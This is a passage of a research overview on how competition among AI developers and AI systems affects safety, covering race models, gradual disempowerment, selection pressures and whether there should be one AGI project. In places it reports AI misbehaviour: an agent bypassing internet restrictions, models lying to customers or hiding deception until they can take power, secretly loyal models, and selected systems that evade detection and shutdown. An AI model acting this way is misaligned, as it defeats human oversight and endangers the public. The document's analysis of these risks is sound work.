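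Decisiveness also determines whether openness is dangerous. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart in capability compete less, while states that are close together cut more corners on safety. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and more dangerous above that. The race between the United States and the Soviet Union to build intercontinental missiles illustrates the danger of secrecy. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans built missiles rapidly because they believed they were far behind, but by 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might not have happened if the Soviet government had credibly revealed its real strength. They also give examples of the other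 combinations of openness and distance, but one case for each is too few to test their model.

They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions remove only part of the danger and its rival gets some of the benefit. AI development is closer to this case, since several developers test and release powerful systems. The same reasoning suggests that each developer would take less care as the number of developers grew.

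### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the leader always wins because it gives up just enough safety to discourage the runner-up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race in which the weaker side may gamble instead. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker but safer version. A state that masters the technology can deploy it without risk, so waiting is valuable if the other side also waits.

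The danger depends on the gap between the states and on how much they fear losing. A laggard that dreads losing and has a reasonable chance of winning with its inferior technology deploys it early, even though it does not understand it well. A close race is safer in this case, because a laggard that had caught up could achieve the same performance with a version it understood better. If the laggard fears losing less, or its early technology is too weak to win, it waits until it has caught up, and a close race is more dangerous.

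Making the technology safer can also increase the total risk. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at once. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can wait too. Reducing that chance from 21% to 16% would therefore encourage both states to deploy when they could otherwise have waited.

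Stafford and colleagues extend the model to three states and find that the safest arrangement still depends on enmity and on how well the early technology works. One leader with two laggards is safest when either is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safest. They suspect, but do not prove, that adding competitors to a close race would make it more dangerous, because each would have less hope of being the first to master the technology safely.

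There is also some experimental evidence that laggards take more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people's choices between safe and unsafe development depend mainly on the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position in the race. As its title indicates, falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. An individual playing a game has much less at stake than a company or government, so this is only weak evidence about how developers behave.

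### When disaster is far worse than losing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with full enmity thinks a rival's success is exactly as bad as a disaster. Someone who fears human extinction may think a disaster far worse, however much they dislike the rival. If a disaster is worth −C instead of 0, the same derivation as before gives a safety level of

s = µ(1 + C) / (en)

With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, ten teams take full precautions if C is at least 4, meaning they think a disaster is at least four times as bad as victory is good. A hundred teams do so only if C is at least 49. Greater fear of disaster can therefore make up for a larger number of teams, but it has to grow roughly in proportion to that number.

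Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar change to argue that states may have a selfish reason to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A pausing state takes every precaution, while a racing state gains speed but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Winning is worth 1, and losing without a catastrophe is worth 0 if the winner gets everything. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe.

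Suppose the two states are equally capable and the race is fairly decisive (equivalent to an m of 10 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula). Roussel and colleagues' equations then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

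In the middle range, mistrust is the obstacle to pausing, and a credible agreement could be enough to keep both states from racing. If luck plays a larger part (m = 5), the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes rational even when a catastrophe would do much less harm. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning an equal contest, the laggard can again be the problem, because it races while the leader pauses when m is 10 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

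Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence that C is near the thresholds, because a poll about whether AI is dangerous does not measure how leaders weigh catastrophe against victory. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues expect that additional states would make a pause harder to sustain, but they do not model this.

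*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that care only about profit. In the model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

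Suppose two firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Both firms earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 5% a year. But one firm might still gain by breaking away, especially if it can hide its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when a rival takes longer to see a firm's new capabilities, because the firm can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance reduces risk in a race where each team chooses once, but openness can help firms hold back when they can watch and respond to each other.

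Ending competition would not remove every reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience, the harm a developer imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. A developer with no rivals could still be impatient for profits or for the benefits of AI, and could ignore some of the harm to the public.

### Whether racing makes rivals race

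Many governments and companies defend racing by saying that their rivals will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this belief can help cause the race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each state's payoff is 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. Racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

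They argue that these payoffs are too favourable to racing. A race between the two states would leave less time for safety research at each level of capability and could lead to war or a loss of control, so they lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1. Racing alone may not bring a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals can steal a model or sabotage a data centre, so they lower that payoff from 4 to 3. With the revised payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

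Even with these changes, a state that cannot influence its rival never does worse by racing. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. The conclusion depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's further claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless or dangerous.

They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how strong this influence would have to be. If a rival is certain to race when a state races, the state does better to hold back as long as there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will then hold back too. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that a true race to AGI had not yet begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems. They also thought that rivals could still be persuaded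 to stay out.

More rivals would make it harder to rely on every rival's restraint. If each rival has an 80% chance of holding back when a leading state does, a state with one rival can be fairly confident, but with four independent rivals the chance that all hold back is only 41%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore favour agreements that the parties can verify and enforce. Such agreements would matter even more with many competitors.

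### The most optimistic developer decides

Having more developers could also increase recklessness, even if none of them wants to beat the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe situations in which several people want what is best for everyone and any one of them can act alone. Each estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates are too high. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether the action is taken.

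In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the true value of the action is V, and each person's estimate is V plus an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one of N people acts when V is negative is

1 − F(−V)^N

For example, suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do harm (V = −1), and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would have a 16% chance of mistakenly releasing it. If several developers could release such a model, the chance that at least one does is about 50% with four developers, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

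The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a historical example. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, because he thought a few would do little harm and provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Like the release of the rabbits, publishing the weights of a harmful AI model cannot be undone.

The calculation assumes that developers make independent mistakes. If they rely on the same evidence and assumptions, adding developers raises the risk less. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 16% however many there were. The calculation also leaves out good releases, which a single overcautious developer might wrongly reject. Having more developers makes these more likely too, so the case for fewer is strongest when a mistaken release would do far more harm than a missed opportunity.

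Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when each of several people could act alone, they should share their evidence or demand a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one example, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimated value of 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. Developers could do this without merging or agreeing on a common plan, but a developer that also wants to win has a reason not to.

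The same problem can affect attempts to slow down. If a pause works only when every developer joins, the developer with the lowest opinion of it decides whether it happens. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly think the pause harmful. Developers could therefore fail to pause even if they all want the best for everyone.

### What developers did in 2026

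Only some of what the leading developers did in 2026 fits the race models. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more precautions when it is further ahead. Anthropic's change also suggests that the closeness of the nearest rival can matter more than the number of rivals, since one close competitor would be enough to rule out a pause.

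OpenAI's behaviour in September is evidence against the view that competition always compels a developer to press on. Although it had close rivals, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

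But this does not prove that OpenAI put the common good ahead of winning. A model that breaks into other people's computers could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a selfish company unconcerned about global catastrophe might also have paused. The pause might also have done OpenAI little harm, because it already had a powerful model on the market. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have paused earlier or for longer with fewer rivals.

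In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the call, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

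AI leaders' calls for coordination do not show how strong the pressure to race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, every developer wants the others to slow down and would accept a binding agreement that slowed everyone, but an unenforced agreement would fail. In the middle range of Roussel and colleagues' model, an unenforced agreement could succeed because each developer would slow down voluntarily if it trusted the others to do the same. Leaders could sincerely call for coordination in either situation.

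These cases also cannot show whether five developers are less careful than two, because they all took place within about eight months, among much the same companies, while AI capabilities and public concern about AI were changing quickly. It would be more informative to see how rivals respond to a long pause by one developer. If they slowed down too, that would support the view that restraint can spread. If they sped up to take advantage of the pause, each additional rival would be another company that a cautious developer has to worry about.

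## Harms from competition and conflict among many AI systems

Competition can make developers careless while they build AI systems, and it continues after companies and governments start using them. At that stage, it may cause harm even if nobody controlling the systems is malicious and no system is strong enough to dominate the rest.

### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several scenarios in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In the first, competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make deals faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other, forming a network that Critch calls the Production Web. Once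 these firms have robotic factories, the network can supply all its own needs.

People have little reason to complain at first, because goods are cheap and the workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. Cheap goods also make it hard to win a case against the firms under competition laws based mainly on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, everyone depends on the factories, which are too well defended to shut down. The firms gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need to survive.

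Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms until stricter countries relax theirs or lose influence. Both versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if one participant drops out and depends little on who does what. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, says that the structure of the market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, explains such a failure better than the conduct of any one firm.

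A reviewer of Critch's post objected that he assumes too much efficiency. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against companies that automate everything. This would slow the process and might stop it if enough human-run firms survived.

Other critics think the story describes ordinary misalignment. An AI chief executive that wanted what its shareholders wanted would warn them of the coming disaster, and would secure food and water if these were running short. A defender can answer that the board, which represents the shareholders, gave up the chance to hear the warning. Meetings with the AI executive slowed the company down, so the board held fewer of them, while wishing that other boards would not do the same. After many such concessions, the executive still follows the board's latest instructions but no longer does what the board members really want.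 If boards lose control in this way, better alignment methods would help, but companies would also need a way to agree on how much oversight to keep.

Critch grants that a singleton could also cover the Earth with factories, but he thinks this is more likely with several actors, because competition favours those that produce fastest. Two close rivals are enough to create pressure to produce quickly. Additional rivals make that pressure harder to relieve, because more parties could break an agreement to slow down.

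### How firms and states hand over decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because firms and states need people. About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even autocracies have had to educate their people to compete, which Kulveit and colleagues count among the causes of democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

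AI could remove this dependence in small steps. A firm first uses an AI system for advice, and its managers check every recommendation. As the system improves, checking becomes the main cause of delay. If the system can make a deal in a minute but a manager needs an hour to check it, a firm that checks every deal completes 8 in an eight-hour day, while a rival that checks none could complete 480. After a year without serious mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money. Once a rival drops them, the firm has to do the same or lose business. People also stop learning skills that AI systems will soon have, which makes it harder for them to go back to making the decisions themselves.

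Governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. A state that relies on human officers and planners may fall behind one that lets AI systems act without waiting for them. As AI companies come to pay most taxes, the government has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. If AI systems also staff the police and the army, the government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

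Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people grow richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, people eventually cannot afford to live because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Rivalry is only one of the motives that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI labour may also be cheaper, partly because employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage or contribute to its pension. AI officials that a government can control don't take bribes, build up a following or object on grounds of conscience. These advantages would appeal even to a government with no foreign enemies. Chin classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, but a monopoly or a world government could also gradually hand over control to AI. It could change course without losing to a competitor, an important advantage over a firm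 or state with rivals. But if it did not, its subjects would have no other government to turn to.

Laws and taxes already restrain competition among people. A factory owner, for example, cannot legally undercut rivals by employing children. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own and progressive taxes on the income they generate. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more effort firms will put into evading it, and countries that adopt such rules may lose influence to those that do not. Redistribution would also give the state economic power over its citizens if most of them lived on its payments, whereas previously it depended on their taxes.

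Optimists point out that a few governments have authority over most of the world's frontier AI, so an agreement would need few parties. These governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and their own AI systems could warn them in time. Later systems could also find and correct the mistakes of earlier ones. These arguments are stronger for a sudden catastrophe than for a gradual loss of human influence. Leaders have an obvious reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill them, but they may see little reason to stop a gradual loss of influence while incomes are rising and crime is falling. Advice from later systems also helps only if people still have enough power to act on it.

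According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. A long interruption could give people time to notice what they were losing. Nobody knows how likely gradual disempowerment is. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 Critch estimated a chance of about 50% that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. That estimate is a personal judgement, and there are no comparable cases to test it against.

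### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition can also change which kinds of AI system are common, even if no individual system changes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others, so it isn't limited to biology. AI systems will probably meet all three conditions, because users adapt them to different tasks, developers base new systems on old ones, and firms copy whatever works best for their rivals.

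Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options and will do better whenever breaking the law undetected is advantageous. If two systems are equally useful, their owners will more readily replace the one that is easier to switch off. The one that has become deeply connected to other systems survives, and later systems are modeled on it.

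How fast selection works depends on how much growth carefulness costs. Suppose careful systems start with 90% of all resources and grow by 8% a year, while careless ones start with 10% and grow by 10%. The careful systems begin nine times as large, and fall to half of the total after

ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 120 years

If AI speeds up the economy so that the two growth rates are 80% and 100%, it takes only about 21 years. Slow-changing institutions would then have much less time to react.

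By the time the careful systems' share has fallen to half, they have grown about 10,000-fold in the slow case and 210,000-fold in the fast one. People who depend on them could be extremely rich, but their safety would depend on what the careless systems do with the other half and on how easy attack is compared with defence.

Being careful may also be a much smaller disadvantage than in this example, because keeping humanity alive and comfortable would take only a tiny part of a vastly larger economy. Suppose careful systems reinvest 95% of their returns and careless ones 99%, with the same rate of return. When the careless systems have grown 10,000-fold, the careful ones have grown about 6,900-fold, and their share has fallen only from 90% to 86%.

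A tax could close even the larger gap. Taking a fifth of the careless systems' annual gains would cut their growth from 10% to 8%, or from 100% to 80%, and keep their share of resources at 10%. But if careless systems with just 1% of all resources found a country that didn't tax them, they would hold half of all resources after about 250 years at the slower rates and 44 at the faster ones. A tax that reaches nine-tenths of the careless systems would therefore only about double the time careless systems take to reach half without a tax.

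Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the shift from programs like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, to systems that learn. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but nobody fully understands what a modern system has learned. This shift suggests that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weak evidence that competition selects for selfish systems. Customers and regulators also help select systems, and they may prefer obedient ones, much as breeders made dogs tamer than wolves. Hendrycks replies that people can only select systems that appear useful and honest, and that appearances become less reliable once the systems know more than their users.

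Selection depends on variety, so more actors tend to speed it up, though each additional actor adds less. If growth rates are normally distributed around 8%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the fastest of two actors grows by 8.6% on average, the fastest of ten by 9.5% and the fastest of a hundred by 10.5%. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could stop the process. A single owner might still select for bad traits by accident, for example by keeping whichever copies report the best results, but the owner could change its criteria without losing to a rival with lower standards.

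### Copies and wages

Robin Hanson imagined an economy of human minds uploaded to computers, where they run too fast for ordinary people to compete with them. In Kulveit and colleagues' summary, competition fills this economy mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Copying also pushes wages down. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5, its owner profits by making another, and each new copy lowers the wage slightly. With enough competition, the wage falls until it barely covers the running cost. Human workers with the same skills would have to accept the same pay, and could not live on it.

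Bostrom considers a similar economy in *Superintelligence*. He also describes a future in which consciousness disappears under competition because it is no longer useful, and the economy keeps growing with nobody to enjoy it.

How far wages fall depends on the number of owners as well as on how cheap copies are. Suppose the first copy could earn $9 an hour, the wage falls steadily as owners add copies, and each copy still costs $1 an hour to run. A single owner makes the largest profit by stopping when the wage is $5. If n owners each decide how many copies to run, the standard economic model of competition between a few firms gives a wage of

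(9 + n) / (n + 1)

This is $3.67 with two owners, $1.73 with ten and $1.08 with a hundred. The harm to workers therefore grows with the number of owners, and most of it comes with the first few rivals. A legal limit on copying could have the same effect as a monopoly, if every country enforced it.

People who own shares or land might not need wages, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning assets would protect their influence. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its wealth. Losing political power is less serious than starving, but people without power might not be able to protect their property for long.

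### Failed coordination and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways AI systems can fail to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when systems with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Conflict occurs when systems with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Conflict in this sense includes overfishing as well as wars and lawsuits.

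Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination in a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American conventions, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained copies failed in 31. Training each model well on its own is therefore not enough to ensure that they coordinate, but because the experimenters gave the models opposite conventions, the result doesn't show how often such failures would happen in practice.

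More capable AI systems should be able to avoid many miscoordination failures by communicating before they act, except when they have to act in a split second. Miscoordination can also happen when one company deploys several incompatible systems, though a single owner can choose one convention for all of them.

Conflict is harder to remove, because each side may gain by doing what harms the group. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a maximum of 100. Its users can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, but if they take 60, the lake is empty in the third month. Each extra tonne caught now means two fewer next month. The temptation to overfish grows with the number of users, because they share this loss. A sole user who takes an extra tonne gains one tonne now and loses two next month. With two equal users, the one who takes it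 loses only one tonne next month, and with ten, only 0.2.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on three shared-resource problems, which involved fishing in a lake, grazing animals on a common pasture and limiting industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. They add that in earlier experiments with learning systems, when one system began to take too much, the others often took more as well. The models of 2026 are far more capable and might foresee the collapse, but they would still have an incentive to take too much. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict, unlike miscoordination, may get worse as systems become more capable.

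The same report describes a 2024 military simulation in which Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in some way, even when peaceful options were available, and arms races began from neutral starting conditions. The models were playing a game with nothing at stake, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a system with lasting goals would do. Their behaviour is more relevant to what might happen if a government asked a language model for advice in a crisis.

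The number of pairs that could come into conflict grows faster than the number of actors. Two actors form one pair, ten form 45 and a hundred form 4,950. If each pair has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious conflict each year, the yearly chance of at least one is 0.1% with two actors, 4.4% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. This calculation overstates the danger of having many actors, because most pairs have little to fight over and many fights would be small. If a hundred actors are equally powerful, a war between two of them involves 2% of the world's power, compared with all of it when there are only two actors. More actors probably mean more conflicts, but people's safety depends at least as much on whether a conflict can spread or harm bystanders as on the number of conflicts.

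### Commitments and automatic retaliation

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expected AI systems to fight partly because neither side could trust the other to keep a bargain. Leskelä's essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* examines how advanced AI systems might make commitments that others would believe. People already do this in special cases. A version of the essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the example of lending an expensive camera to a sibling, which feels safer than lending it to a stranger because the siblings will meet again. A mechanism that worked for many kinds of promise would let strangers make such deals too.

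The same ability can also cause conflict. Suppose two systems are dividing something worth 100, and each can either be flexible or commit itself to taking 80. Two flexible systems get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 80 and the other accepts 20, because a fight would leave both with nothing. If both commit at the same moment, they fight. When neither can see the other's choice, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to commit with a probability of 60%. They then fight 36% of the time, and each gets 32 on average instead of 50. Both would do better if they could make a conditional promise, such as to accept 50 as long as the other does. The kind of commitment and the order in which systems commit therefore matter as much as the ability to commit. Hammond and colleagues list limiting AI systems' power to commit as a possible remedy.

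Critch's "flash war" stories show how dangerous a rigid commitment to retaliate could be. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and deter an attack by threatening total retaliation. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, people make the final decision, but they have public orders to retaliate and the faulty system misinforms them. So leaving the decision to a person helps only if that person has the time to question the system's information and the authority to act on their doubts.

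A competent AI system should be able to predict this danger and warn its government against such an arrangement. Leaders might still trust an incompetent one because it had performed well at other tasks or because they feared a rival would react faster. This kind of war requires at least two armed actors, and each additional country with automatic retaliation adds another system that could raise a false alarm.

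## One AGI project or several

Governments can change the number of AI actors. The United States, for example, could merge its leading developers into one AGI project, or shut down all but the leader. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar ask whether this would be wise. They assume that only the United States and China could build AGI soon, so China would remain a competitor either way. They compare how hard one project or several would race, how well they would protect their models from theft, and how concentrated power would become.

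### Racing

A merger would end the race between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think the gain may be modest. Teams within one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful, since they have reasons to examine each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want and can recognise them.

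One critic replied that developers had shared little safety research that their rivals could use in products. The critic later added that many customers kept using capable models that lied to them. Customers might also be unable to recognise the most dangerous models, which would behave well until they had a chance to take power. One side of the exchange ended up preferring two projects to one or six.

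The effect of a merger on the race with China could go either way. A larger lead would allow the United States to slow down when its systems were about to pass human level, so faster progress now could leave more time for caution later. A merger would pool the companies' chips. At the end of 2025 the five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, a total OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to reach at the rate it had been growing. The gain would come only once, though, and China could respond by merging its own developers.

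China might also blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal American models. Bureaucracy could slow the merged project down. Davidson and Hadshar think that if the United States had merged its companies to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

Their critics disagree about whether a single project would be fast or slow. Some expect it to be slow, because one organisation is unlikely to be as well run as the best of several competitors. One of these critics sees this as a reason to merge, since slower progress leaves more time to solve alignment. The reply was that bureaucracy also slows safety work and makes people less competent at it. Another critic expects a merger to speed up progress, because a monopolist can charge high prices for its models and pay its researchers less. A single project could also pause to investigate a warning sign without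 losing ground to a domestic rival.

### Protecting models from theft

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. A critic of Davidson and Hadshar argues that with several projects, an attacker needs to break into only one. Suppose an attack on a single project has a 50% chance of success. If there are three projects and the attacker divides its effort, the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of stealing at least one model would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

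One reply is that security only has to be good enough, and that the American government could probably protect between two and five projects at close to the highest level. If that reduced the chance of theft to 2% for each project, the total risk would be 2% with one project and 6% with three, and this threefold difference would matter much less than it would if the risk were high.

Merging could also make theft more likely. Three companies with 100 employees each might become a national project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. Another critic objected that thieves are attracted by a model's capability, so one project and several should be compared at the same level of capability. The reply was that the merger itself would help persuade the Chinese government that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect one project to do more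 to protect models from less capable thieves than from China.

### Power in few hands

Davidson and Hadshar oppose a merger mainly because they think it would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any single company, and no American rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best models, since companies with competitors lose customers if they hold their best models back, while a monopolist can sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the strongest for itself. The government has limited attention, so it would work more closely with one project than with five, and the government and the project would become less independent of each other.

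At worst, a small group could use AI to seize the government, because AI soldiers and officials that obeyed whoever ran the project would not refuse to join a coup. The group could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. Ministries and armed forces might then adopt the model without knowing about this loyalty.

Having several projects makes it harder for a small group to seize power using AI, because the plotters are less likely to have the only advanced systems and more outsiders have the expertise to notice that a model is secretly loyal to them. If each independent team that examines a model has a 30% chance of finding a secret loyalty, there is a 76% chance that at least one of four teams will find it. But companies rarely let rivals examine their unreleased models, so the protection depends on access as well as the number of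 teams. Fierce competition can also help the plotters by giving a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks.

An attempted coup could also let a misaligned AI system take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons and communications, and the need for secrecy would make it hard to have other people check those systems.

Davidson and Hadshar mention one case in which a merger would spread power more widely. If the United States would otherwise get far enough ahead of China to dominate the world, a merger that slowed American progress would help China keep up.

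One critic replied that power concentration matters only if people stay in control of AI. If the first AGI is likely to be misaligned, how careful its developer is matters much more than how many other projects there are. The dispute is therefore partly about how likely misalignment is, and Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a resulting catastrophe below 10%. The reply to the critic was that even if the chance were much higher, a single project might not be safer, because it could intensify the race with China.

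Even a well-meaning project could wrong the people it left powerless. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. Power may also change the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who would object if they did not, and the leaders of a project that needed nobody would not face that pressure. The project would also attract people who want power, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that ruthless people often win control of such organisations.

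The same essay lists the errors of a single organisation among the dangers of a unipolar world. One organisation will probably spend less than a whole industry would on attacking its own systems to find faults, so a deceptive model is more likely to pass its tests. The essay adds that unipolar government has historically gone together with totalitarianism and even genocide. This is weaker evidence, since nobody has ever governed the whole world and the worst regimes had foreign rivals.

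Readers of Davidson and Hadshar disagreed over whether nuclear fusion is an example of an error that no rival could correct. In the 1960s researchers were trying many reactor designs, but one of them, the doughnut-shaped tokamak, then received most of the government funding for about half a century. Some readers argued that this drastically slowed progress because hardly anyone could afford to test the alternatives. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and computers regardless of who funded it. If a single AGI project settled on one alignment method and progress stalled, it might be similarly hard to tell whether the method was poor or the problem was difficult, because no competitor would be trying another approach.

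### Fewer attempts to build AGI

A critic of Davidson and Hadshar argues for a single project by comparing building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing. If attack is easy enough, an aligned system built three months earlier may not stop a misaligned one from causing a catastrophe. The critic would prefer one controlled process that inspects each system, uses the aligned ones to improve alignment methods, and builds the next only when it is more likely to be aligned.

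Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If five projects each build one at about the same time, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 41%. If a single project builds five in turn, and what it learns from each aligned system halves the risk from the next, the chance is 18%. Most of this reduction comes from building the systems in sequence. Five companies could also achieve it if a regulator made them take turns and share what they learned, and a single project would lose it by training all five systems at once.

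The reply was that one good project might save the others. It could share a solution to alignment, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads to misaligned systems that seek power, or show that a company can develop AGI safely and still make money. The critic put the chances that these would make a real difference to the risk, if they happened, at 75%, 30% and 20% respectively, but doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with their competitors. The two sides also have different periods in mind. According to the reply, one bad project may indeed matter more than one good one when AI can design weapons able to destroy the world, but this is still some years away.

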